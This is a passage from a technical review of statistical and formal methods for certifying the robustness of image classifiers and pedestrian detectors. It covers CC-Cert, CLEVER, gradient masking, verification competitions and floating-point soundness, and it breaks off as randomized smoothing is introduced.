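If the scores fail the normality test, one proposed remedy is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores pass, and mark the rest as uncertified. This discloses the gap, but each new range is another chance to pass by luck, and the excluded disturbances may be the dangerous ones.

### CC-Cert: a bound from an estimated average

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, avoid the normal curve. For each random transformation of an image, such as a rotation, they record Z, the largest change in the confidence of any label. As in PRoA, the label can't change while Z stays below half the gap between the original image's two highest confidences, here called d. For every positive number t,

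P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td)

This inequality always holds, but the expected value on the right, called an exponential moment, is unknown. CC-Cert estimates it from 200 random transformations, tries 500 values of t up to 10,000, and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest result, and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

Pautov and colleagues prove that the final figure is very unlikely to fall below the right side of the inequality, assuming the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. The proof also treats t as fixed, although the algorithm selects it using the data.

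The assumption fails for rare, severe failures. Suppose 1 transformation in 10,000 makes the network almost certain of a wrong label, while the others barely change the output. For large t, the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is then about 100 times its mean, and the bound could be too low more than 99% of the time without contradicting the theorem. A test of 6,000 transformations misses the failure 55% of the time. At t = 10,000, the formula gives a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ whenever every recorded Z is at least 0.0025 below d, whereas the exact binomial bound for 6,000 trials without a failure is 5 in 10,000.

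For an ordinarily trained network and 500 CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, CC-Cert certified a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6% of the images, while 73.4% kept the right label at every angle on a fixed grid. For combined changes of scale and brightness, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 13.4% of MNIST images, but only 10.2% and 13.0% kept the right label at every setting on the grid. If the certified and grid percentages refer to the same images, CC-Cert certified at least three images for which the coarse grid search found a failure.

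Pautov and colleagues point out that CC-Cert needs fewer samples than the Clopper-Pearson bound because it uses the size of each change as well as whether the label changed. Knowing the size is useful, but it can't replace observations in the tail. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) already uses CC-Cert as its robustness certificate, and reports that its method of shrinking networks raises "certified robustness" by up to 42%.

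### The robustness margin, with and without a curve

A fitted curve is much safer if the quantity of interest lies within the range of the data. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues in Leiden and Aachen use such a curve in *Robustness Margin* to summarise worst-case robustness. For each correctly labelled image, they use formal verification to find the critical size, the largest disturbance size at which no disturbance changes the label. The robustness margin is the disturbance size that all but a small share σ of these images withstand, with σ = 5% in the experiments.

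The non-parametric estimator assumes nothing about how the critical sizes are distributed. It sorts them and uses the binomial distribution to choose two as the ends of a confidence interval. With 100 images, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest to the eleventh-smallest value. The parametric estimator assumes that the logarithms of the critical sizes are normally distributed and calculates the interval from their mean and standard deviation.

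Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the parametric and non-parametric estimators on three MNIST networks, drawing 1,000 random samples at each sample size from 10 to 850 images. The parametric estimator needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the non-parametric one needed at least 200. The parametric intervals consistently overlapped with the reference, which was the non-parametric result from 850 images. The non-parametric estimator was unreliable with fewer than 20 images. Even with 20, the smallest critical size is above the true margin in 36% of samples, and in those samples the whole interval overstates robustness.

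They caution that three networks are too few to settle how reliable the parametric estimator is. For these three, the fitted curve halved the work, and they could check the curve because about 42 of the 850 reference images lie below the 5% point. If σ were 0.0001, the non-parametric estimator would need 29,956 images for a 95% lower bound on the margin. The parametric formula would still give an answer from 100 images, but they couldn't check that answer with a reference sample of 850.

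## Choosing the disturbances to test

A bound that is correct for the tested disturbances still overstates robustness on the road if the test team chose milder disturbances than the camera will encounter. Suppose the team adds random pixel noise to 29,956 recorded encounters and the pedestrian detector misses none. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, which is the limit, so the detector passes. But on the road, one encounter in a hundred involves strong motion blur, which the team didn't test, and the detector misses 5% of the pedestrians in those encounters. These misses alone bring the failure probability to 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Testing ten times as many noisy encounters without a miss would lower the bound to 0.1 in 10,000, even further below the failure probability on the road.

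In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang and colleagues use an inequality that limits this kind of error:

failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in the test + d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, blurred encounters have a probability of 1 in 100 on the road and zero in the test, so d is at least 0.01, a hundred times the acceptance limit. For images, d is usually close to 1. If the noise in use changes each of 3,072 pixel values by up to 17 steps and the noise in the test by up to 16, d is almost exactly 1, although the difference would hardly affect most networks. The inequality is therefore seldom useful, and the team has to test the disturbances that the camera will encounter in use.

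### Why testers use pixel noise

Uniform noise moves every pixel value by a random amount within a fixed range, and Gaussian noise draws the amount from a bell curve. Both take one line of code and require no photographs of bad weather. Weak noise doesn't hide a pedestrian, so the correct label stays the same. Both kinds of noise have known probability densities, which are needed to compute the weights in importance sampling. Of the fifteen estimators that Zhao lists, twelve use noise of limited size, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters the characters of a text. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers choose uniform or Gaussian noise only as an illustration. They expect the assessor to pick a distribution for each application and justify it with evidence, which is often infeasible.

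Pixel noise is a mild test because its effects largely cancel. In the toy classifier from the first section, independent shifts of up to 16 steps caused a wrong label in about 3% of draws. Suppose that each value's shift has the same distribution as before, but all the values in each 8 × 8 patch of the image now shift by the same amount, and the classifier's multipliers have the same sign throughout a patch. The standard deviation of the total rises from 512 to about 7,100, and the failure probability to about 45%. If each patch instead had as many multipliers of +1 as of −1, the shared shifts would cancel completely and the classifier would never fail.

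Most real disturbances affect neighbouring pixels together, and many depend on the image. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so it wipes out edges and leaves flat areas almost unchanged. Glare drives part of the image to full brightness, which erases the detail there. JPEG compression discards fine detail in small blocks, in the same way each time. Fog lowers the contrast, especially for distant objects. Fog also changes pixels by far more than the usual noise limits. In the fog formula from the first section, even the lowest opacity, 0.4, raises a black pixel by 51 steps where M is 0.5.

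Noise also changes from one image to the next, while a scratch on the lens stays in the same place. Like the dark coat in the first section, the scratch can cause a miss in every image of an encounter. A team that draws new noise for each image will overestimate how often the detector recovers from a miss.

### Searching for the worst distribution

Because the true perturbation distribution is unknown, Wang and colleagues propose to look for the least favourable one. For an image x with the correct label y, they define

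non-parametric robustness at x = the minimum of P(h(x + ε) = y) over all distributions ω in a set 𝒫

The disturbance ε comes from ω, and every distribution in 𝒫 stays within the size limit γ. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since there may be no single worst distribution.) Any fixed distribution in the set gives at least this value, and no distribution can do more damage than an ideal attacker, so

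worst-case robustness ≤ non-parametric robustness ≤ robustness under a fixed distribution

If 𝒫 contains every possible distribution, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions repeats a successful attack every time. The two differ only because of the distributions the assessor excludes.

Nobody can search all distributions, so the method searches a family of Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K normal distributions:

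1. A small neural network reads features of the image, its label, both or neither, and sets the weight, centre and spread of each component.
2. The software draws a short list of numbers from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes the result into the range ±γ.
3. Training adjusts the small network so that the disturbances lower the score of the correct label relative to the best wrong one. It uses only training images that the classifier labels correctly.
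4. The software then draws disturbances from the finished mixture for correctly labelled test images and counts how often the label stays correct.

The next table gives results for a ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The model's accuracy without any disturbance was 56.99%, and each figure in the table is its accuracy under a disturbance as a share of that. The noise, the learned mixture and the attack may change each pixel value by up to 16 steps.

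| Disturbance | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Brightness change, mildest level | 99.96% |
| JPEG compression, mildest level | 99.33% |
| Uniform noise | 95.17% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.26% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, mildest level | 71.61% |
| Learned mixture | 53.20% |
| Motion blur, mildest level | 33.78% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

The share of failures rises from about 5% under uniform noise to 47% under the learned mixture. For the CIFAR-10 network from the first section, the same change lowers robustness from 97.21% to 76.29%. For all twelve ordinarily trained networks, robustness under the learned mixture lay between the attack and fixed-noise results.

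### Is the learned estimate conservative?

Wang and colleagues' estimate is conservative compared with uniform noise, but not necessarily conservative enough for certification, which requires an estimate no higher than the true minimum robustness. A search can't guarantee this, because each distribution it tries gives only an upper bound on the minimum. If the search misses a worse distribution, the result overstates robustness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that restricting the search to mixtures makes the estimate less conservative than the ideal measure.

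The paper's own results show that its search can stop well above the true minimum. A distribution that may depend on the image can also ignore it, so allowing this dependence can't raise the minimum, as the paper proves. Yet for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 73.25% when the disturbances ignored the image and 84.17% when they depended on it. The second search therefore ended at least 10.9 percentage points above its minimum. Adding image dependence to label dependence also raised the estimate, from 64.88% to 76.27%. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently leads to lower estimates.

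Another variant skips the smooth enlargement and optimises the disturbance of every pixel directly. It found a distribution under which the same CIFAR-10 network scores only 36.92%, less than half the 76.29% in the main results. Wang and colleagues left this variant out of their main experiments because it was computationally demanding, unstable and hard to extend to larger images. These reasons are sensible, but the main figure still overestimates the minimum by at least 39 points.

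The result also depends on how well the tester searches. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate for a three-component mixture fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. The main experiments used 50 rounds on the full data. When the search for ResNet18 used image features from a ResNet50, the estimate rose from 76.27% to 86.41%. A manufacturer that runs the search itself would get a higher score by searching poorly, so a regulator would have to specify the procedure or run the search independently.

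Another limitation is that the learned estimate is not a lower limit on robustness to the disturbances a camera encounters. Motion blur at its mildest level did more damage than the learned mixture on 16 of the 21 networks tested, including all nine that had undergone adversarial training (training on images altered by an attack). This doesn't contradict the theory, because blur probably changes some pixels near edges by more than 16 steps and so falls outside the set 𝒫.

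The estimate can also be too pessimistic, because the mixture adapts to the classifier's weaknesses and uses no recordings of real disturbances. A good camera in daylight may never produce such disturbances. A large gap between the uniform and the learned result is still a useful warning that the claimed robustness depends on the choice of noise. If the team fixes the learned mixture and draws new trials from it, they can also calculate an exact binomial bound, but this bound too is valid only for that mixture.

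### What PRBench compares

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare ways of training robust classifiers. It covers 229 networks, spanning 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven image datasets. For each test image, the benchmark draws 100 random disturbances at each of several sizes and runs four attacks.

The main finding is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as well as worst-case robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training kept 94.85% of labels correct under uniform noise of about 31 steps, compared with 70.48% for training with uniform noise and 47.07% for ordinary training. The noise-trained network had almost no worst-case robustness, but it labelled 94.17% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 83.83% for the adversarially trained one.

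PRBench also shows that the type of pixel noise matters. At the same size limit, the ordinarily trained network scored 47.07% under uniform noise but only 30.60% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The network trained with uniform noise fell from 70.48% to 48.09% when the test used Laplace noise, while the adversarially trained network lost less than 4 points. All three types of noise disturb each pixel independently, so these results don't show whether the adversarially trained network would be as stable under fog or blur.

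Multiplying the robustness scores by the accuracy on undisturbed images, as in the first section, can reverse a ranking. Under uniform noise of about 8 steps, the adversarially trained network has a robustness score of 99.63% and the ordinary one 97.64%, but the products are about 84% and 93%. The adversarially trained network therefore gives a wrong label more than twice as often. At about 20 steps, it is better on both measures, with 82% of all images correct compared with 72%, so which network is safer depends on the strength of the noise in deployment.

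A hundred draws per image are enough to compare averages over thousands of images, but too few to establish high robustness for a single image. The strictest standard PRBench reports requires an image to keep its label in at least 99 of the 100 draws. An image that fails under 3% of disturbances still has a 19% chance of meeting that standard.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict results in real weather?

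Corruption benchmarks use software to imitate disturbances that pixel noise leaves out. The most common set, published by Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019, has fifteen corruptions at five levels of severity. It includes three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation, and JPEG compression. A team can apply them to any collection of clear photographs without waiting for bad weather.

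The largest comparison with real weather concerns segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They compared scores under the fifteen corruptions, at middle severity, with scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.759 for the average over all corruptions and 0.867 between synthetic and real snow. It was only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between changed brightness and real night scenes.

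Synthetic corruptions cannot replace photographs of real conditions in certification. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that they are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which makes the same comparison, argues that researchers need not photograph the real conditions. But with a correlation of 0.349, the synthetic fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the two sets of scores were equally high. If every network scored exactly 20 points lower in real weather, the correlation would be 1, and the synthetic test would overstate the robustness of every network.

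Part of the correlation may also arise because better networks do better under all conditions. Scores under synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores under synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest this is because the frost corruption lays a half-transparent picture over the scene, but general differences in network quality could produce the same result.

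There is less evidence for detectors. Mahin and colleagues tested their five detectors, trained on clear daytime scenes, on the real photographs in ACDC. Average precision, which combines correct detections and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, fell by up to 62.90% at night. Across the changed conditions, detection worsened most for buses and least for cars. The study did not include synthetic corruptions, so it can't show whether tests with artificial fog or darkness would have predicted these losses.

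Real photographs of bad weather are also too scarce to replace synthetic ones. The fog images that Mahin and colleagues used contain only 238 labelled people and 23 buses. Even if a detector found all 238 people, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 1.25%, treating each person as an independent trial. Another collection, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). The same paper notes that researchers usually report average precision rather than the result at the confidence threshold a vehicle would use. A detector can have good average precision and still miss many pedestrians at that threshold.

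Testers can check that synthetic weather looks like real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compares its artificial rain and snow with real photographs, using two measures of appearance for each. At every severity level, the measures have to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper states that this checks only appearance, not whether rankings carry over to real weather. If a measure rises with the strength of the rain, the upper cut-off also excludes the heaviest tenth of real rain, where a pedestrian detector would probably miss the most people.

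## Attacks, CLEVER and formal verification: bracketing the worst case

Random trials reveal little about what an attacker could do to a perception system, however carefully the team chooses the disturbances. Against an attacker, what matters is the true radius of an image, which is the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the output wrong. (Kielhöfer and colleagues' critical size is practically the same quantity.) It is rarely possible to compute the true radius of a large network directly, but testers can enclose it between two numbers:

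verified radius ≤ true radius ≤ smallest disturbance found by an attack

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true robustness radius. If changing each pixel by up to 3 steps turns "pedestrian" into "background", the radius is at most 3. The lower bound is the largest perturbation size for which formal verification has succeeded.

A tester who concludes from a failed attack that no harmful disturbance exists overestimates robustness. Treating the verified radius as the true one underestimates robustness, because many verifiers are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove some true properties. The underestimate is easier to correct, since a better verifier or more computing time can raise the verified radius, whereas a failed attack does not show whether a better one would succeed.

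### A detector with two neurons

A toy detector shows how far apart these numbers can be. Its only input is d, the change in an image's brightness in steps. It has two neurons of a very common kind, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 3 + d)

h₂ = max(0, 1 + d)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For the undisturbed image, d is 0, so h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the score is 1. While d is at least −1, h₁ and h₂ change by the same amount, so the score stays at 1. Below −1, h₂ stays at zero while h₁ keeps falling. The score reaches zero at d = −2, so the true radius is 2 steps.

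Most attacks rely on the gradient of the score. The score is flat at d = 0, so such an attack has no direction to follow. It would fail even with an allowance of 16 steps, and the tester might report that the detector withstands 16 steps, eight times the true radius. A cruder attack that tries d = 3 and d = −3 succeeds and gives an upper limit of 3 on the radius.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when harmful disturbances exist but the gradient doesn't lead an attack to them. JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels can cause it by accident, because both round values, and a tiny change in the input does not change a rounded value. If a car's camera compresses its images before they reach the detector, a gradient attack on the whole chain may fail for that reason alone.

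*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) showed how often masking had misled researchers. It examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness even against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks that worked around the masking broke six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the disturbance sizes for which the designers had claimed robustness. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

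The masking had three causes. Some defences used operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient's direction changed from one run to the next. A few ran the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported high robustness. Under the stronger attack, the combination was much less robust than adversarial training alone, so the encoding had reduced the robustness it appeared to add. In the designers' own tests, adversarial images made for a different network had fooled theirs more often than a direct attack had. This was a sign that the direct attack was too weak, because an attacker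 with full access should never do worse than one without.

Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. A larger allowance should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the disturbance every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. A regulator can check most of these from a table of results. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, and Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case.

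### AutoAttack and current practice

Researchers now commonly test with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three follow gradients, while the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that lower the right label's score, so it works without gradients. The fixed settings prevent a team from overstating its own network's robustness by tuning the attack badly.

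The accuracy that remains under AutoAttack is an upper limit on worst-case robustness. Further attacks can lower it but never raise it, and nobody knows how far it would fall under the best possible attack. Because AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, designers can also tune a defence to them, and a defence may defeat all four for reasons unrelated to robustness. Careful evaluators therefore treat AutoAttack as a minimum test and add attacks designed for the particular defence, like those of Athalye and colleagues.

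### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a measure that does not depend on any attack. Their score, CLEVER, estimates a lower limit on the true radius from the steepness of the network's outputs. Let g be the right label's score minus a wrong label's score, and suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of disturbance anywhere within a distance R of the image. The wrong label then can't overtake the right one until the disturbance reaches g/L, so

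true radius ≥ min(g/L, R)

With several wrong labels, the guaranteed radius is the smallest result across them. L, the local Lipschitz constant, is the size of the largest gradient of g in the region. In the two-neuron detector, g and L are both 1, so with R = 5 the formula gives a guaranteed radius of 1, half the true value.

The formula is a theorem, and it would give a valid certificate if the tester knew L. For a deep network, the tester can only compute gradients at sampled points. The largest sampled gradient is never above L and usually below it, so putting it into the formula would overstate the radius. CLEVER tries to correct this by extrapolation:

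1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, compute the gradient of g at each, and record the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted curve as the estimate of L.

The choice of curve comes from extreme-value theory. If the distribution of the sample maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as the sample grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which nearly all images passed. As with RoMA's normality test, a pass is weak evidence about the region beyond the data, where the upper end of the curve lies.

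Attacks provide a partial check on CLEVER scores, because a true lower limit can never exceed the size of a disturbance that an attack has found. Weng and colleagues compared the two on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks. With disturbances measured by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the score for the Inception-v3 network exceeded the attack's disturbance on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. The score certainly overstates robustness for those images, although Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. For the other two networks, the score exceeded the attack's disturbance on at most 4% of the images.

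When Weng and colleagues measured disturbances by the largest change to any input value, the CLEVER score never exceeded the smallest disturbance found by an attack. On average, though, the score was only about a tenth to a third of that size. They suggest that such a gap may point to a stronger, undiscovered attack, but an estimate that is far too low would produce the same gap.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

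Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network. The function rounds each input value to one of many closely spaced levels, so the image hardly changes and the network remains as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point practically never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and highly robust. If the two-neuron detector first rounded d up to a whole step, CLEVER with R = 5 would give a radius of 5, even though darkening the image by 2 steps would still make the detector miss the pedestrian.

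CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which satisfies the theory. He points out that narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. The same problem can arise without a staircase. If the steepest part of the region takes up a billionth of its volume, all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss it 99.95% of the time, and a curve fitted to the other gradients can't reveal it. Goodfellow's main practical worry is that someone who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

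*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score is intended for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged, which it nearly does. The CLEVER team tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs, adding either JPEG compression or a reduction from 8 bits to 3 bits per colour. The scores hardly rose, as they should, because neither step makes the network much more robust. Goodfellow had also worried that rounding inside the computer could reduce gradients to zero. The paper answered that this problem arises mainly in the final scaling to confidences, and CLEVER uses the network's outputs from before that step.

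The reply solves the staircase problem for users who know there is a staircase, and Goodfellow had already conceded that such users might get reasonable estimates. The score is still an estimate, not a bound. The Inception-v3 results include scores above the true radius, although nobody had masked that network's gradients, and neither paper gives a confidence level for the score. CLEVER can help a designer compare versions of a network, but a certificate that lists the CLEVER score as a guaranteed radius may overstate robustness by an unknown amount.

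### Proof by interval bounds

A guaranteed radius requires a calculation that covers every disturbance in the range, including those that no sample contains. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. For the two-neuron detector and brightness changes of at most 0.4 steps, it works as follows:

1. The input d lies between −0.4 and 0.4.
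2. So h₁ lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.4.
3. The score is at least 2.6 − 1.4 − 1 = 0.2.

The score stays above zero, so no change of up to 0.4 steps can make the system miss the pedestrian. The failure probability for this image is therefore zero under every perturbation distribution that stays within 0.4 steps.

For changes of up to 1.5 steps, the same calculation puts h₁ between 1.5 and 4.5, h₂ between 0 and 2.5, and the score between −2 and 3.5. These bounds don't prove that the detector is safe, although its true score never falls below 0.5 in this range. The method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but the lowest h₁ occurs at d = −1.5 and the highest h₂ at d = 1.5, so no single image produces both. Interval arithmetic can therefore verify this detector only for radii below 0.5, a quarter of the true value. In a deep network, this slack can grow from layer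 to layer.

Interval arithmetic is sound because it never declares a false property true, but it isn't complete because it fails to prove some true properties. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack can be complete if a tester treats every failed attack as a proof of safety. Every safe network then passes, but so do many unsafe ones.

Verifiers can become complete by splitting the problem into cases. If we divide the range of d, from −1.5 to 1.5, into four equal parts, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the score in each, and the proof succeeds. Splitting on whether h₂ is active takes only two cases. Where h₂ is active, the two occurrences of d cancel and the score is exactly 1. Where h₂ is zero, the score is 2 + d, which is at least 0.5 in this range. Modern verifiers carry such formulas through the network in place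 of plain intervals, and split a case only when the formulas are too loose to settle it. This strategy, called branch and bound, eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample, but 50 neurons that can switch on or off allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. In practice the verifier often runs out of time and returns "unknown".

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools at the July 2026 event. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams a year earlier. α,β-CROWN won both times. Each task consists of one network, one property and a time limit, often a minute or two. In the main track of 2026,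 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

We can infer little about a pedestrian detector from the 94%. Nearly a third of the tasks come from a single benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs each. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and, if the attack fails, computes bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the main track, so many tasks aren't especially hard.

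Several benchmarks do concern vision, and they show the limits of formal verification. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and takes ordinary photographs as input, but it appears in only 18 tasks, some of which change a single pixel. The traffic-sign networks take images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and most of their parameters are limited to +1 and −1 to save computation. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a car's camera moves when the engine vibrates.

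Object detectors are harder to verify because they produce many boxes and the property has to refer to all of them. The competition's main detector benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of the original core. Its images measure 52 × 52 pixels, and a full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many. For each image, the detector outputs 845 boxes, five for every cell of a 13 × 13 grid. The property holds if, under every allowed disturbance, the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with sufficient confidence. The property does not limit false alarms, and it concerns only one image, whereas the pedestrian detector has to succeed over a whole encounter.

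The competition report also shows that the bracket can remain wide even with a leading verifier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Undecided images may or may not be robust, so the true share of robust images lies between the share proved robust and the combined share of proved and undecided images.

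| Images and largest change per value | Network | Correct without disturbance | Proved robust | Undecided | True robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
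| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

At 2 steps, the wide network has the lower proved share but might still be the more robust of the two, so a regulator who compared only the proved shares could reject the better network. Nearly 35 days of computing time went to the 2,994 images that remained undecided. Provable robustness also comes with lower accuracy on undisturbed images, of which the networks trained for 8 steps label only about 57% correctly.

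### Wrong proofs

A verifier is software and can contain errors. Ladner and colleagues, who count missing counterexamples as incorrect results, report 94 incorrect results for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. One newcomer had 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so answering raises a tool's expected score whenever the answer is more than about 94% likely to be right. This threshold is lax for a proof in a certificate, although it is strict for a competition.

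The count also misses some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore counts as correct if no other tool refutes it, and nobody notices that the verifier has overstated robustness. To catch such cases, the SoundnessBench benchmark includes networks with built-in counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to supply a proof that independent software can check.

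Not every "verified" result comes from a proof, either. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Another tool, NNV, can switch to a statistical method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A certificate based on formal verification should therefore name the method as well as the tool.

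### The verified network and the running network

Even a flawless proof usually concerns a network that no computer runs. Verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a car's computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact result needs one binary digit too many. The order of addition then affects the answer:

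(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both lines equal 1. Exact addition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference, but rounded addition is not. A neuron may add thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such sums among units that work in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and it can even vary between runs on the same machine.

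Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval bounds computed for one order of addition may not contain the result of adding in a different order, even if the verifier rounds every limit outward. They also show that a malicious supplier could exploit this gap to get a harmful network past every verifier they tested.

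The gap also matters for honestly built networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and found images for which a complete verifier had declared a range of disturbances safe, but the running network gave a wrong label within that range. These cases lay extremely close to the boundary between two labels, so they are probably rare among ordinary camera images, but an attacker can look for them.

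Near that boundary, it may be unclear which answer is right. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical violations in counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges might have to accept both. In 2026 the organisers required the disturbed input to obey its limits exactly and checked the output with a fixed version of one software package. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because a borderline case could give a different result on another system.

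A proof can cover the running network if the order of operations is fixed and known, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Integer or fixed-point arithmetic is another option, because it avoids the problem or keeps the rounding error within known limits. A verifier can also require the score to stay above a small margin instead of zero, but this helps only if the margin exceeds the largest rounding error the car's computer can produce. In each case, the certificate has to specify the hardware, software version and number format, and changing any of them requires a new check.

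## Randomized smoothing: worst-case certificates from random samples

Formal verifiers can still prove little about networks as large as those in a car. Randomized smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee for a network of any size using only random trials, but the car has to run a smoothed classifier in place of the original network. The smoothed classifier adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the camera image, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most frequent label. An attacker who changes the image slightly can change only a limited share of these labels, so a label that leads by a wide margin remains the most frequent.

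Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most testers now use. Let f be the original network, or base classifier, and g the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

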